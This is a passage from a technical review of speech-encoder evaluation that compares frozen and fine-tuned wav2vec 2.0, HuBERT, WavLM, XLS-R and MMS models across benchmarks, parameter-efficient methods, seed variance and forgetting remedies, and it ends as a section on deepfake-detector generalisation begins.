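Some fine-tuned runs also failed. Scores for the Base encoders trained on 2,700, 3,000 and 7,700 hours fell almost to zero. On another task, which combines transcription with grammatical analysis, the same three encoders all had a WER of exactly 100% and a character error rate (CER) of exactly 88.40% after fine-tuning. These identical figures suggest that training collapsed to the same useless output each time. All three encoders fine-tuned well for translation, so the encoders were not the problem. On THERADIA, Parcollet and colleagues report one learning rate for all frozen runs and one for all fine-tuned runs, and no search over either.

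Only five encoders (1K-base, the three 14K encoders and XLS-R xlarge) beat or roughly matched filterbanks in both columns. The rankings of these five in the two columns correlate at 0.6. This is weak evidence from so few encoders, but it does not suggest that the frozen scores were meaningless.

### Translation from French

Parcollet and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on TEDx talks, translating from French into English (50 hours of training speech), Spanish (38 hours) and Portuguese (25 hours). These are BLEU scores, for which higher is better:

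| Encoder | English, frozen | English, fine-tuned | Portuguese, frozen | Portuguese, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7K-large | 19.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 14K-large | 19.0 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 21.8 |
| 14K-xlarge | 18.4 | 24.4 | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| XLS-R xlarge | 13.9 | 22.7 | 1.8 | 21.3 |

For English, the frozen and fine-tuned rankings of the twelve encoders have a correlation of 0.73, so the frozen scores predicted the fine-tuned order fairly well. But 7K-large, which had the best frozen score, scored 19.0 after fine-tuning, more than five points below 14K-xlarge. The frozen test also overstated the importance of French-only training. XLS-R xlarge was five points behind the best French encoders when frozen and less than two points behind after fine-tuning.

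For the two xlarge encoders, fine-tuning helped most on Portuguese, the language with the least labelled speech, even though large encoders are expected to overfit small datasets. The frozen and fine-tuned systems had different Transformer heads and training recipes, so unfreezing the encoder may not explain the whole gain.

Later French work has continued to use fine-tuning. In *Pantagruel*, Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) compare the LeBenchmark 2.0 encoders with newer French ones pre-trained with data2vec 2.0 on up to 114,000 hours of speech. They discard the parts of the network used only for pre-training and fine-tune the encoder for each task.

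### ML-SUPERB's frozen test in 143 languages

The multilingual benchmarks began with *ML-SUPERB* (Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues, 2023), a strict version of SUPERB's design. It freezes the encoder, takes a weighted sum of its layers and trains a small head on that sum. The head, which has about six million weights, halves the number of time steps and then applies two Transformer layers. It is trained with CTC. The tasks are speech recognition (scored by CER), language identification, and both at once.

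The benchmark covers 143 languages, from English to endangered ones such as Totonac. For 123 of them, the head trains on either ten minutes or one hour of speech from each dataset. The other 20 languages have only five training recordings each, to test learning from very few examples. Shi and colleagues kept the training sets small because larger ones might push scores too high to distinguish encoders, earlier work had shown that ten minutes can be enough for reasonable results, and the computation had to stay manageable. A full evaluation of one encoder takes up to three days on four consumer graphics cards.

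XLS-R, with 317 million weights, did best overall. With an hour of speech per dataset, it had a CER of 22.0% on multilingual recognition, against 59.3% for filterbanks. Surprisingly, English Base encoders beat their Large versions. HuBERT Base, for example, had a CER of 31.4%, against 37.7% for HuBERT Large. Shi and colleagues suggest that the Large encoders generalise less well to other languages.

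The way the head was trained may be another cause. ML-SUPERB uses a single learning rate, 0.0001, for every encoder and task, whereas SUPERB searches for the best one, and some ML-SUPERB runs clearly failed. Wav2vec 2.0 Large identified the language of 8.0% of recordings when the head learned only that task, and 78.2% when the head also learned to transcribe. Both runs used the same frozen encoder, so the 8.0% is weak evidence about what the encoder contains.

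The first challenge kept the frozen encoder and the fixed head. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge*, report on 12 submitted encoders and 54 new sets of recordings, which brought the total to 154 languages. The new recordings formed a hidden test that included conversations and singing. The CER of XLS-R for joint recognition and language identification, again with an hour per dataset, was 37.7% on this test, up from 22.9%.

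Different encoders led the public and hidden tests. MMS-1B, a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with 965 million weights that Meta trained on 1,406 languages, led the public ranking. On the hidden test, with an hour of speech per dataset, it scored 934 on SUPERB's combined scale, behind XLS-R at 962. NWHC1, a modified encoder, scored slightly higher than XLS-R, at 967. Its developers replaced the last three layers of an existing encoder with copies of layers 17 to 19, because the top layers had lost information about the words. The findings paper lists the existing encoder as a smaller MMS model, but gives XLS-R's training data for it.

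Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirement for a single fixed head in *ML-SUPERB 2.0* for two reasons. Zaiem and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues, had shown that the choice of head can change the ranking of encoders. Users also have different budgets and requirements, so one small head cannot represent what they will build. Version 2.0 therefore allows larger heads, fine-tuned encoders and supervised models, as well as two methods that adapt an encoder without changing its original weights.

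### How adapters and LoRA work

An adapter is a small network placed inside each encoder layer. It takes a vector h, shrinks it to a few numbers, applies a simple non-linear function g, expands the result to the original size and adds it to h:

h′ = h + U · g(D · h)

Here D is the matrix that shrinks the vector and U is the matrix that expands it. Training changes only D and U. Their initial values make the added term close to zero, so training begins from the pre-trained encoder's behaviour. If an adapter shrinks vectors of 1,024 numbers to 64, it has 2 × 1,024 × 64, or about 131,000, weights.

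LoRA changes the weight matrices that the encoder already has. For a matrix W it learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix W has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 1,024 and B is 1,024 by 16, so training sets only 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many. However, the correction can change W in at most 16 independent directions.

LoRA training searches only a small region of encoder weights around the released checkpoint, so its ideal score lies between the ideal frozen and fine-tuned scores. Adapters add new parts to the network, so their ideal score is at least as good as the frozen one but could be better or worse than the fine-tuned one.

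Actual scores need not follow this order. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Efficient-Tuning Methods in Self-Supervised Speech Models*, tested the methods on seven SUPERB tasks with SUPERB's heads. The table shows five of the tasks for HuBERT Base, in percent. Lower is better for words, phonemes and diarization. The row for bias terms shows BitFit, which trains only the constants that the network's layers add to their outputs.

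| Method | Encoder weights trained or added | Words, WER | Phonemes, error rate | Diarization, error rate | Speaker identification, accuracy | Intent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, last layer | 0 | 7.09 | 7.74 | 7.05 | 64.78 | 96.39 |
| Frozen, weighted sum | 12 | 6.42 | 5.41 | 5.88 | 81.42 | 98.34 |
| LoRA | 0.29 million | 6.94 | 8.74 | 7.39 | 62.90 | 96.57 |
| Bias terms only | 0.10 million | 9.34 | 4.23 | 5.13 | 83.68 | 99.50 |
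| Adapters | 0.60 million | 5.88 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 87.71 | 99.60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.7 million | 6.35 | 2.45 | 9.32 | 66.48 | 99.10 |

Adapters beat full fine-tuning on four of these five tasks while training less than 1% as many encoder weights. They also beat the frozen weighted sum on all five. Full fine-tuning did worse than the weighted sum on both speaker tasks, by 15 points on speaker identification. The head received information from all the layers in the weighted-sum row but only from the last layer in the other rows, so full fine-tuning may have done worse partly because the encoder had to rebuild speaker information in that layer.

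Adapters were also less sensitive to the learning rate. In phoneme recognition, fine-tuning had an error rate of 2.81% at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 100% at 0.0005. Adapters had error rates between 2.81% and 3.24% at learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. With one hour of transcribed speech, adapters had a WER of 31.67%, against 35.38% for fine-tuning and 43.84% for the weighted sum. With ten hours, fine-tuning had a WER of 15.30%, against 16.67% for adapters, but repeated runs varied by more than that difference.

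LoRA performed worst, and Chen and colleagues suspect that modifying the attention part of each layer, as LoRA does, is less useful for speech than placing adapters after the feed-forward part. But LoRA's scores were close to those of the frozen last layer on most tasks, and identical on slot filling (an F1 of 86.25%), so another possible explanation is that the LoRA weights hardly changed during training. Pasad's later gains with LoRA on HuBERT Base, described above, show that the method can work on speech encoders.

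### Error rates in ML-SUPERB 2.0

ML-SUPERB 2.0 provides up to an hour of training data per language and dataset in 142 languages, 20 of which are again limited to five recordings. The system transcribes each recording and identifies its language. Shi and colleagues tested two 24-layer encoders with about 300 million weights each, XLS-R and the smaller version of MMS. They limited training to about 100 million weights so that groups with modest hardware could take part, and ran full fine-tuning only for comparison.

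They tried each setting with a head trained by CTC alone and, except for the original small head, with a head that adds an attention decoder. The larger heads come in three designs: Transformer, Conformer and E-Branchformer, a relative of the Conformer that processes local and global patterns in parallel branches. Every head receives a weighted sum of layers. The table shows the average CER over the 122 languages with normal amounts of data, in percent:

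| Setting | XLS-R, CTC | MMS, CTC | XLS-R, with decoder | MMS, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, small head of 2023 | 24.8 | 24.7 | | |
| Frozen, large Transformer head | 20.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 18.8 |
| Frozen, large Conformer head | 22.9 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| Frozen, large E-Branchformer head | 18.2 | 20.4 | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Adapters, large Transformer head | 20.6 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 21.9 |
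| LoRA, large Transformer head | 20.3 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Layers 1–6 fine-tuned, small head | 20.5 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Layers 9–14 fine-tuned, small head | 18.5 | 15.5 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Layers 19–24 fine-tuned, small head | 22.0 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| All layers fine-tuned, small head | 15.8 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

Tuning the middle layers worked best in all four columns. For MMS with CTC, tuning layers 9 to 14 gave an error rate of 15.5%, the lowest in the study, while tuning all the layers gave 27.4%, worse than leaving the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning of the same encoder with a decoder reached 15.9%, so the 27.4% came from a failed run rather than a limit of MMS.

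A frozen encoder with a strong enough head came close to the best fine-tuned systems. The E-Branchformer head with a decoder was 1.1 points behind the best result for each encoder. This head has about 100 million trainable weights, so the results compare placing them in the head with placing a similar number in the encoder's middle layers.

The large heads explain nearly all of the improvement that the LoRA and adapter runs show over the 2023 baseline. Adding LoRA to the large Transformer head changed the error rate by at most 0.4 points in either direction. Adapters made no real difference to XLS-R and made MMS worse by more than three points. These runs provide little evidence about how adapters compare with fine-tuning, because a head of some 90 million weights had already produced most of the improvement.

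Which encoder scores higher also depends on the setting. With the small frozen head, XLS-R and MMS are level. XLS-R leads by 2.2 points with the E-Branchformer head and CTC, and MMS leads by 3.0 points when the middle layers are fine-tuned.

Supervised models did not do better. With its encoder frozen and a large Transformer head, the medium-sized Whisper had a CER of 21.0%, the same as MMS. Fine-tuning its top six layers raised its CER to 26.8%, and fine-tuning had also hurt Whisper in SLUE-PERB. Fine-tuning lowered OWSM's CER from 27.8% to 24.9%. When Shi and colleagues used the models' own decoders and tuned the top decoder layers, the error rates were 25.6% for Whisper and 40.0% for OWSM. On the languages with only five recordings, however, frozen Whisper had the lowest error rate, at 27.4%, just ahead of MMS with its middle layers tuned, at 27.7%.

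### Differences between languages and datasets

Error rates varied widely across languages. The best configuration had an average CER of 15.5%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and a CER of 62.7% on the worst language. The worst language was usually Lao or Min Nan Chinese. Compared with the small frozen head, tuning the middle layers of MMS lowered the average CER by nine points but the worst language's CER by only five, from 67.6%.

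The source of the recordings can matter as much as the language. In the same configuration, the CER for Urdu was 21.8% on Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, and 56.9% on FLEURS. This 35-point gap is larger than any difference between the settings in the table. A ranking based on one dataset per language may therefore depend heavily on which dataset the benchmark's developers picked.

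### Frozen, partial and LoRA systems in the 2025 challenge

*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all the limits on entrants, who could use any data and any pre-trained model provided the finished system ran offline in about 46 gigabytes of graphics memory. The hidden test covered 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. The organisers' baselines used frozen encoders, a weighted sum and a two-layer Transformer head. Three teams entered five systems, all of which ranked above the baselines.

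The best frozen baseline was XEUS, an encoder trained on more than 4,000 languages, with a CER of 40.2% on the standard test. The best submission was about 19 points lower. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Alumäe and Fedorchenko, 2025) describes the overall winner, which chooses among three recognisers according to the language: a fine-tuned SeamlessM4T (a supervised translation and transcription model), MMS-1B with a custom adapter for each language, and a version of MMS that needs no training on the target language. Such a system shows what is achievable, but its lead over a frozen baseline also reflects extra data and the choice of models.

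The team that came second ran a more controlled comparison. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Speech Models on ML-SUPERB 2.0*, trained frozen and partially fine-tuned systems with the same number of trainable weights, about 260 million. The frozen system has a 12-layer head. The fine-tuned one has a two-layer head and spends the remaining weights on one block of encoder layers. They also reran the organisers' baseline for MMS-1B and tried LoRA with a one-layer head, which trains far fewer weights. The table shows the CER in percent, averaged over languages:

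| System | MMS-1B | XEUS | OWSM-CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 12-layer head | 27.9 | 23.8 | 45.8 |
| Best fine-tuned block | 17.1 (layers 25–36) | 21.6 (layers 12–19) | 28.2 (layers 8–13) |
| LoRA | 16.3 | 26.5 | 32.4 |

OWSM-CTC is a supervised model whose training did not cover all the benchmark's languages. XEUS led MMS-1B by four points with frozen encoders but trailed it by 4.5 after partial fine-tuning. MMS-1B, which has 48 layers, did best with a block of layers just above the middle, while XEUS did best with its upper layers.

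Matching the number of trained weights makes fine-tuning look better than it should. MMS-1B gained 10.8 points over a 12-layer head on the frozen encoder. The baseline with a two-layer head scored 22.3%, better than the 12-layer head, which probably overfitted. Against that baseline, partial fine-tuning gained 5.2 points and LoRA 6.0.

On unfamiliar accents and dialects, fine-tuning layers 25 to 36 raised the CER from the frozen baseline's 32.7% to 34.5%, while LoRA lowered it to 28.5%. LoRA had this advantage only with MMS-1B. With the other two encoders, it did worse than partial fine-tuning on both tests, perhaps because it adapted only their attention matrices, and their layers do more of their computation outside attention.

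Wang and colleagues then added labelled recordings for about twenty weak languages and an extra training objective for language identification. Together these lowered the CER of the fine-tuned MMS-1B from 17.1% to 15.6%. Most of the improvement was in the languages with five training recordings, where the error rate fell from 24.6% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning accounted for about three quarters of the total 6.7-point gain over the frozen baseline, and the additional data and objective accounted for the rest.

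These figures come from the development sets, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose the layers to tune, so the figures are probably slightly optimistic. Frozen baselines can also score very differently on the hidden test. The organisers' baselines for MMS-1B and XEUS scored 22.3% and 22.4% on the development set, but 57.1% and 40.2% on the hidden test.

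## Eight fine-tuning recipes on nine checkpoints (2026)

In the ML-SUPERB tests, the best layers to fine-tune differed between MMS-1B and XEUS. In July 2026, four researchers at Kyoto University published *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, which tests how much the best recipe depends on the checkpoint. They fine-tuned nine checkpoints with eight recipes on speaker identification, intent classification and emotion recognition. No recipe was best for every checkpoint, and several failed completely on some of them. Changing only the random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training recordings, could turn a failed run into one of the best, or the reverse.

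### Recipes and checkpoints

In each recipe, the head receives the last layer, the fourth layer from the end (layer 9 in a Base encoder), or the weighted sum of all layers. The encoder is either fully trainable, or has its convolutional layers frozen, or has both those layers and the first four Transformer layers frozen. The Kyoto group used eight of the nine possible combinations, leaving out the weighted sum with the most freezing.

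The checkpoints are HuBERT Base and Large, WavLM Base, Base+ and Large, and four versions of wav2vec 2.0, two pretrained on LibriSpeech and two on the parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli. The group trained every combination of checkpoint, recipe and task with one seed, and repeated the runs with two more seeds for three Base checkpoints, one per family. The 360 runs took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 per run.

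For each checkpoint and task, the group used the McNemar test to find which recipes were not significantly worse than the most accurate one, and called these the top group.

### The best recipe changes with the checkpoint

The table shows speaker identification accuracy for three of the eight recipes, all with the same seed:

| Checkpoint | Last layer, nothing frozen | Last layer, convolutional and first four layers frozen | Fourth layer from the end, convolutional layers frozen |
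|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, LibriSpeech | 65.90% | 78.33% | 0.06% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, VoxPopuli | 63.43% | 76.50% | 0.06% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, LibriSpeech | 41.56% | 82.94% | 0.06% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, VoxPopuli | 90.66% | 90.15% | 88.11% |
| HuBERT Base | 68.34% | 83.53% | 87.53% |
| HuBERT Large | 91.73% | 93.86% | 93.35% |
| WavLM Base | 11.39% | 50.27% | 71.48% |
| WavLM Base+ | 9.34% | 58.67% | 63.76% |
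| WavLM Large | 91.00% | 92.30% | 88.21% |

The recipe in the last column is the best of the eight for HuBERT Base but useless for three of the wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints. A developer who tested it only on HuBERT Base would have reported a four-point gain over the recipe in the middle column, but the gain would not have carried over to WavLM Large or any wav2vec 2.0 model.

The other two tasks show less. On intent classification, every run that converged scored above 98%, which left little room for improvement. On emotion recognition, all eight recipes tied for HuBERT Large, with accuracies from 71.15% to 72.72%, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good because the test set is small. The scores fit a test set of 1,085 recordings, the size of the first of SUPERB's five folds, so the group apparently ran only that fold. The 1.57-point gap between the highest and lowest scores would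 then be 17 recordings. Under the McNemar test, a gap of that size is not significant if there are more than about 75 recordings (7% of the set) that only one of the two systems gets right.

### Collapsed runs and new seeds

A system with 0.06% accuracy does no better than guessing and probably gives nearly every recording the same answer. The Kyoto group marked 62 of its 360 runs as failures to converge, 41 of them in speaker identification, although all the runs finished training normally. The failures that fell to chance all used the fourth layer from the end. The other failures were WavLM Base and Base+ runs on speaker identification that scored between 7% and 29%. HuBERT Large, WavLM Large and the Large VoxPopuli model had no failures.

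The repeated runs show how much depends on the seed. These are speaker identification accuracies again:

| Checkpoint and recipe | Seed 1337 | Seed 2048 | Seed 7395 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base, layer 9, nothing frozen | 0.06% | 0.06% | 83.02% |
| HuBERT Base, layer 9, convolutional layers frozen | 87.53% | 86.70% | 87.38% |
| WavLM Base, layer 9, nothing frozen | 72.37% | 0.06% | 71.01% |
| WavLM Base, layer 9, convolutional layers frozen | 71.48% | 69.31% | 65.60% |
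| wav2vec 2.0 Base, layer 9, convolutional layers frozen | 0.06% | 62.36% | 0.06% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, last layer, first four layers also frozen | 78.33% | 78.38% | 77.38% |

Some of the differences between checkpoints in which recipe worked best held across seeds. Under all three seeds, HuBERT Base did best with layer 9 and frozen convolutional layers, and wav2vec 2.0 Base did best with the last layer and the most freezing. The evidence is weaker for WavLM Base and Base+, which share a design and differ in training data. With nothing frozen and layer 9 as input, Base reached 72.37% and Base+ collapsed. This difference may come from the seed rather than the training data, because Base also collapsed under another seed and the group ran Base+ with only one.

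Other recent studies have had the same problem. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), on recognising the speech of people with impaired articulation, first reported that LoRA in an encoder's upper layers had an error rate 1.52 points lower than LoRA in the middle layers, and the confidence interval excluded zero. After training with three seeds, the gap was 0.83 points, and the interval ran from 2.06 points better to 1.86 points worse for the upper layers. The upper layers' advantage over LoRA in all layers held up, at 1.31 points.

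A significance test on a single run misses the variation between training seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measures this variation in a speech recogniser built on a language model and trained with six seeds. For the ethnic group with the highest error rate, the WER varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The speech encoder was frozen in all six runs, so freezing it does not remove the variation.

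### Reliability or ceiling

The Kyoto researchers explain their results by what they call elicitation match. They propose that a pre-trained checkpoint already has a certain capacity for a task, which fine-tuning draws out, and that one recipe beats another mostly because it succeeds more often with that checkpoint. Both recipes may be able to reach the same top score. They argue that if recipes differed mainly in their ceilings, the better ones would not collapse on some checkpoints, and changing the seed could not move a run from failure into the top group.

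With the last layer as input, the best possible score with full fine-tuning is at least as good as with partial fine-tuning. Yet freezing the convolutional and first four layers gave a better result for eight of the nine checkpoints, so the extra freezing must have made training more likely to get close to the best possible score.

The eight recipes may differ in the best score they can reach. For HuBERT Base, layer 9 with frozen convolutional layers beat the last layer with more freezing by 2.6 to 4.0 points with every seed. The gap could come from a real difference between the two recipes' best possible scores, or from a learning rate that suits one of them better. The results don't show which, because every run used the same training settings, and estimating a recipe's best score requires searching for the settings that reach it.

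### Fine-tuned against frozen speaker identification

The frozen scores in this table come from SUPERB's weighted sum. The fine-tuned scores are for the first seed. The last column uses the recipe with the best test score, a choice that slightly favours fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Frozen, best learning rate | Last layer, whole encoder fine-tuned | Best of the eight recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 81.42% | 68.34% | 87.53% |
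| HuBERT Large | 90.33% | 91.73% | 93.87% |
| WavLM Base | 84.51% | 11.39% | 72.37% |
| WavLM Base+ | 89.42% | 9.34% | 63.76% |
| WavLM Large | 95.49% | 91.00% | 92.30% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 13 points for HuBERT Base and by 73 for WavLM Base. Even the best recipe left all three WavLM encoders below their frozen scores. The fine-tuned scores alone would suggest that WavLM Base is far worse than HuBERT Base at recognising speakers, but its frozen score is three points higher.

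For HuBERT Base, much of the loss may come from the learning rate, since its frozen score at the software's default rate was only 67.37%, about the same as its fine-tuned score. Chen and colleagues got a similar result, 66.48%, when they fine-tuned HuBERT Base on the same task in their study of adapters.

WavLM's 11% is not its limit. Chen and colleagues, who developed WavLM, fine-tuned it for speaker verification by training a stronger head on the frozen encoder for 20 epochs, then training both together for five. WavLM Base+ had an EER of 0.84% and HuBERT Base 0.989%, the same ranking as in the frozen test. The task was different and had more training data, but an encoder that had lost its information about speakers could not have reached such a low error rate.

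### Settings written for a frozen encoder

To keep the comparison controlled, the Kyoto group took its optimiser, learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths from SUPERB's configuration files, which SUPERB's developers wrote for training small heads. In S3PRL, the software that runs SUPERB, the default settings for speaker identification freeze the encoder, use a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and train for 200,000 steps with no warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate from near zero). The 2021 fine-tuning benchmark started its encoders at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

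Earlier work on the same encoder family shows what such settings can do. Vaessen and van Leeuwen (2021), in *Fine-tuning wav2vec2 for speaker recognition*, trained wav2vec 2.0 Base on VoxCeleb2 with several learning-rate schedules and three seeds each:

| Schedule | EER |
|---|---|
| Constant 10⁻⁵ | 50.0% |
| Constant 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.71% |
| Decay from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.42%, and one of three runs failed |
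| Warm-up to 10⁻⁵, then constant, then decay | 1.97% |

An EER of 50% is chance level. The first and last rows have the same peak rate, so the schedule alone accounts for the difference between a useless system and the best one in the table. The researchers called a warm-up phase "critical for stable and good performance". If the Kyoto runs used a rate ten times higher without warm-up, collapses are to be expected. This explanation is untested because the Kyoto group did not repeat its failed runs with other settings.

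No single corrected setting would have been fair either, because the best learning rate can vary with the training set even for one checkpoint on one task. Vaessen and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Training speaker recognition systems with limited data*, searched twelve learning rates for each of four training sets. The best peak rate for wav2vec 2.0 was 1.78 × 10⁻⁴ on three of them and about 32 times lower, 5.62 × 10⁻⁶, on the fourth, which had only 100 speakers.

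Training length also mattered. On the full VoxCeleb2 set, wav2vec 2.0 had an EER of 4.20% after 100,000 steps and 5.90% after 400,000. ECAPA-TDNN, trained from scratch, improved from 4.61% to 3.93%, so wav2vec 2.0 was ahead at 100,000 steps but behind at 400,000.

### Which checkpoints and inputs the study compared

Two of the four wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints appear not to be purely self-supervised. The Kyoto paper lists only LibriSpeech's 960 hours as their pre-training data. *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues), the model card for the Base version, describes it as "pretrained and fine-tuned" on those 960 hours, and the model transcribes LibriSpeech's clean test set with a WER of 3.4%. The card for the Large version, *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h*, gives the same description and a WER of 2.8%.

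So the LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli versions of wav2vec 2.0 differ in more than their pre-training data. In the 2021 benchmark, wav2vec 2.0 Base had already recognised speakers less well after fine-tuning if it started from a transcription checkpoint. The additional difference between the two versions also weakens the clearest case of checkpoint dependence across seeds, since one of them is the wav2vec 2.0 Base model whose best recipe differed from HuBERT Base's.

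The weighted sum was probably not active for the six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT checkpoints. Their main results contain 36 pairs of runs that should differ only in whether the head received the last layer or the weighted sum. In 33 of these pairs, the two accuracies are identical to four decimal places, which would hardly ever happen with different inputs. None of the 18 WavLM pairs match. The paper doesn't mention the matches. If the weighted sum was inactive, the study compared six distinct recipes on most of its checkpoints, and it provides little evidence about whether a weighted sum helps fine-tuning.

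### Forgetting and its remedies

Besides collapsing to chance, fine-tuning can fail through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the encoder learned in pre-training. Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2024), in *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization*, tested ways to prevent this in speech recognition. They trained data2vec Base and XLSR-53 on either 10 hours of English from GigaSpeech or 50 hours of Danish read speech. They measured WER on test data from the same source and on Common Voice, which has more varied accents and recording conditions.

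The simplest remedy, the two-phase method, trains only the head for the first three epochs and then the whole network, similar to wav2vec 2.0's original recipe. Vaessen and van Leeuwen's 2022 experiments support the idea. Freezing wav2vec 2.0 for the first quarter of training lowered its EER from 7.18% to 6.38% on one small dataset and from 15.16% to 14.52% on another, averaged over three runs.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight move but charges for moving the important ones. It adds a penalty to the task's loss:

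L(θ) = L_task(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after pre-training, F_i (its Fisher information) measures how sensitive the pre-training loss is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 50, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 1.0 if F_i is 4 and 0.0025 if F_i is 0.01. The encoder therefore adapts mostly through weights that have little effect on the pre-training loss.

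Replay continues the pre-training task during fine-tuning. At each step after the first epoch, the system also trains on a batch of the original prediction task with a probability of 25%. The table shows WERs for XLSR-53, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | English, same source | English, Common Voice | Danish, same source | Danish, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
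| Full fine-tuning | 28.85% | 60.69% | 10.99% | 30.41% |
| Two-phase | 27.42% | 56.19% | 11.21% | 28.94% |
| LoRA | 26.68% | 50.83% | 10.37% | 24.70% |
| EWC | 27.21% | 51.12% | 10.35% | 24.44% |
| Adapters | 28.80% | 50.61% | 18.85% | 33.34% |
| Replay of LibriSpeech | 27.54% | 53.98% | 9.29% | 23.56% |
| Replay of the fine-tuning data | 28.60% | 53.17% | 11.22% | 29.48% |

The remedies helped most on speech unlike the training data. LoRA cut the English error rate by 8% on speech from the training source and by 16% on Common Voice. For Danish, the cuts were 6% and 19%. A benchmark that tests only on the training source would miss most of this benefit. Replaying English audiobooks gave the best Danish results, which suggests that general knowledge of speech was worth keeping even when it came from another language.

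The frozen row shows a failure of training rather than a lack of useful information in the encoder. The head was two dense layers that process one time step at a time, and data2vec Base reached 33.38% on the English data with the same head. Fine-tuning data2vec beat freezing it by 6.5 points on the same source and by only 2.7 on Common Voice.

To check that forgetting was responsible, Zaiem and colleagues measured how well data2vec could still do its pre-training task after each epoch. After two-phase training, its loss on that task was about twice as high as with replay and six to seven times as high as with LoRA or EWC. They conclude that less forgetting goes with better recognition. The gap between two-phase training and the other methods fits this conclusion, but the order of the other three does not. By this measure, data2vec forgot about three times as much with replay as with LoRA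 or EWC, yet replay had a slightly lower average English WER (24.33%, against 24.76% for LoRA and 24.57% for EWC).

LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every rank that Zaiem and colleagues tried, but EWC with a badly chosen λ and replay with a badly chosen frequency did worse than using no remedy. Adapters had been the best method and LoRA the worst on HuBERT Base in 2022, but in this study, on Danish, adapters did badly and LoRA did well. The 2022 study put LoRA in the attention part of each layer and this one put it in the feed-forward part, which may explain the reversal.

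### Requirements for a fair fine-tuned benchmark

A fine-tuned benchmark would have to give every encoder the same hyperparameter search, since settings that suit one encoder can work badly for another. The search should cover the learning rates of the encoder and the head, the warm-up, the training length and an initial period with the encoder frozen. The rules would also fix the head, its input layers and the number of runs per entrant. Developers should include the frozen encoder as a candidate and choose among the candidates on validation data. The results table would then almost never include a fine-tuned score far below the frozen one, like WavLM Base's 11%.

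Entrants would need to name the exact checkpoint and state any labelled training it has already had. They should report every seed, including the failures. For HuBERT Base with layer 9 and nothing frozen, the average over three seeds is 27.7%, which is not close to the score of any single run. It is more useful to report the share of runs that converge and the accuracy of those runs. If a run converges with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs does is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 70% for p = 1/3 and k = 3. A developer can spot a collapse on validation data and train again, so the main drawback of an unreliable recipe is the extra computing time.

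Using several seeds matters more when the recipes being compared differ only slightly. In *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a synthetic speech detector had an error rate of 0.307 with one training objective and 0.349 with the standard one. With the next seed, the first objective's error rate was 0.575. Training only the head narrowed the differences between objectives for every detector in that study, but did not remove them.

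All this takes a lot of compute. Testing seven learning rates, then running two extra seeds at the best one, takes nine runs per encoder and task. At the Kyoto study's average of 28 GPU-hours per run, that is about 250 GPU-hours, and about 125,000 for all 495 encoder-task combinations that SUPERB covered by 2024. Adapters could reduce this, because in the 2022 study they tolerated a much wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning and so would need a smaller search.

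## Speech deepfake detection on unseen datasets (2026)

The Kyoto study, like most of the tests described so far, drew its training and test recordings from the same collections. A speech deepfake detector decides whether a recording is genuine or was produced by a speech synthesiser or voice conversion program. The recordings it has to classify rarely come from the same source as its training data, because whoever makes a fake chooses the program and the compression. Researchers therefore train detectors on one dataset and test them on others. This shows whether frozen and fine-tuned encoders keep the same ranking on unfamiliar data.

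The usual measure is again the EER, with fakes in the place of impostors.

### Why detectors fail on new recordings

Most groups train on ASVspoof 2019 LA, which has 2,580 genuine and 22,800 fake training recordings of 20 speakers. Six programs generated the fakes, and the genuine speech comes from VCTK, a collection of studio recordings of about 100 people reading sentences.

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, trained twelve detector designs on ASVspoof and tested them on In-the-Wild, a new set of 37.9 hours of internet clips of celebrities and politicians. The design that did best on ASVspoof had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2% there and 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

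New fakes could be harder to detect, or they could just be different from the ones in the training data. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated these explanations. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The increase in error from a familiar dataset D to a new one D′ is then

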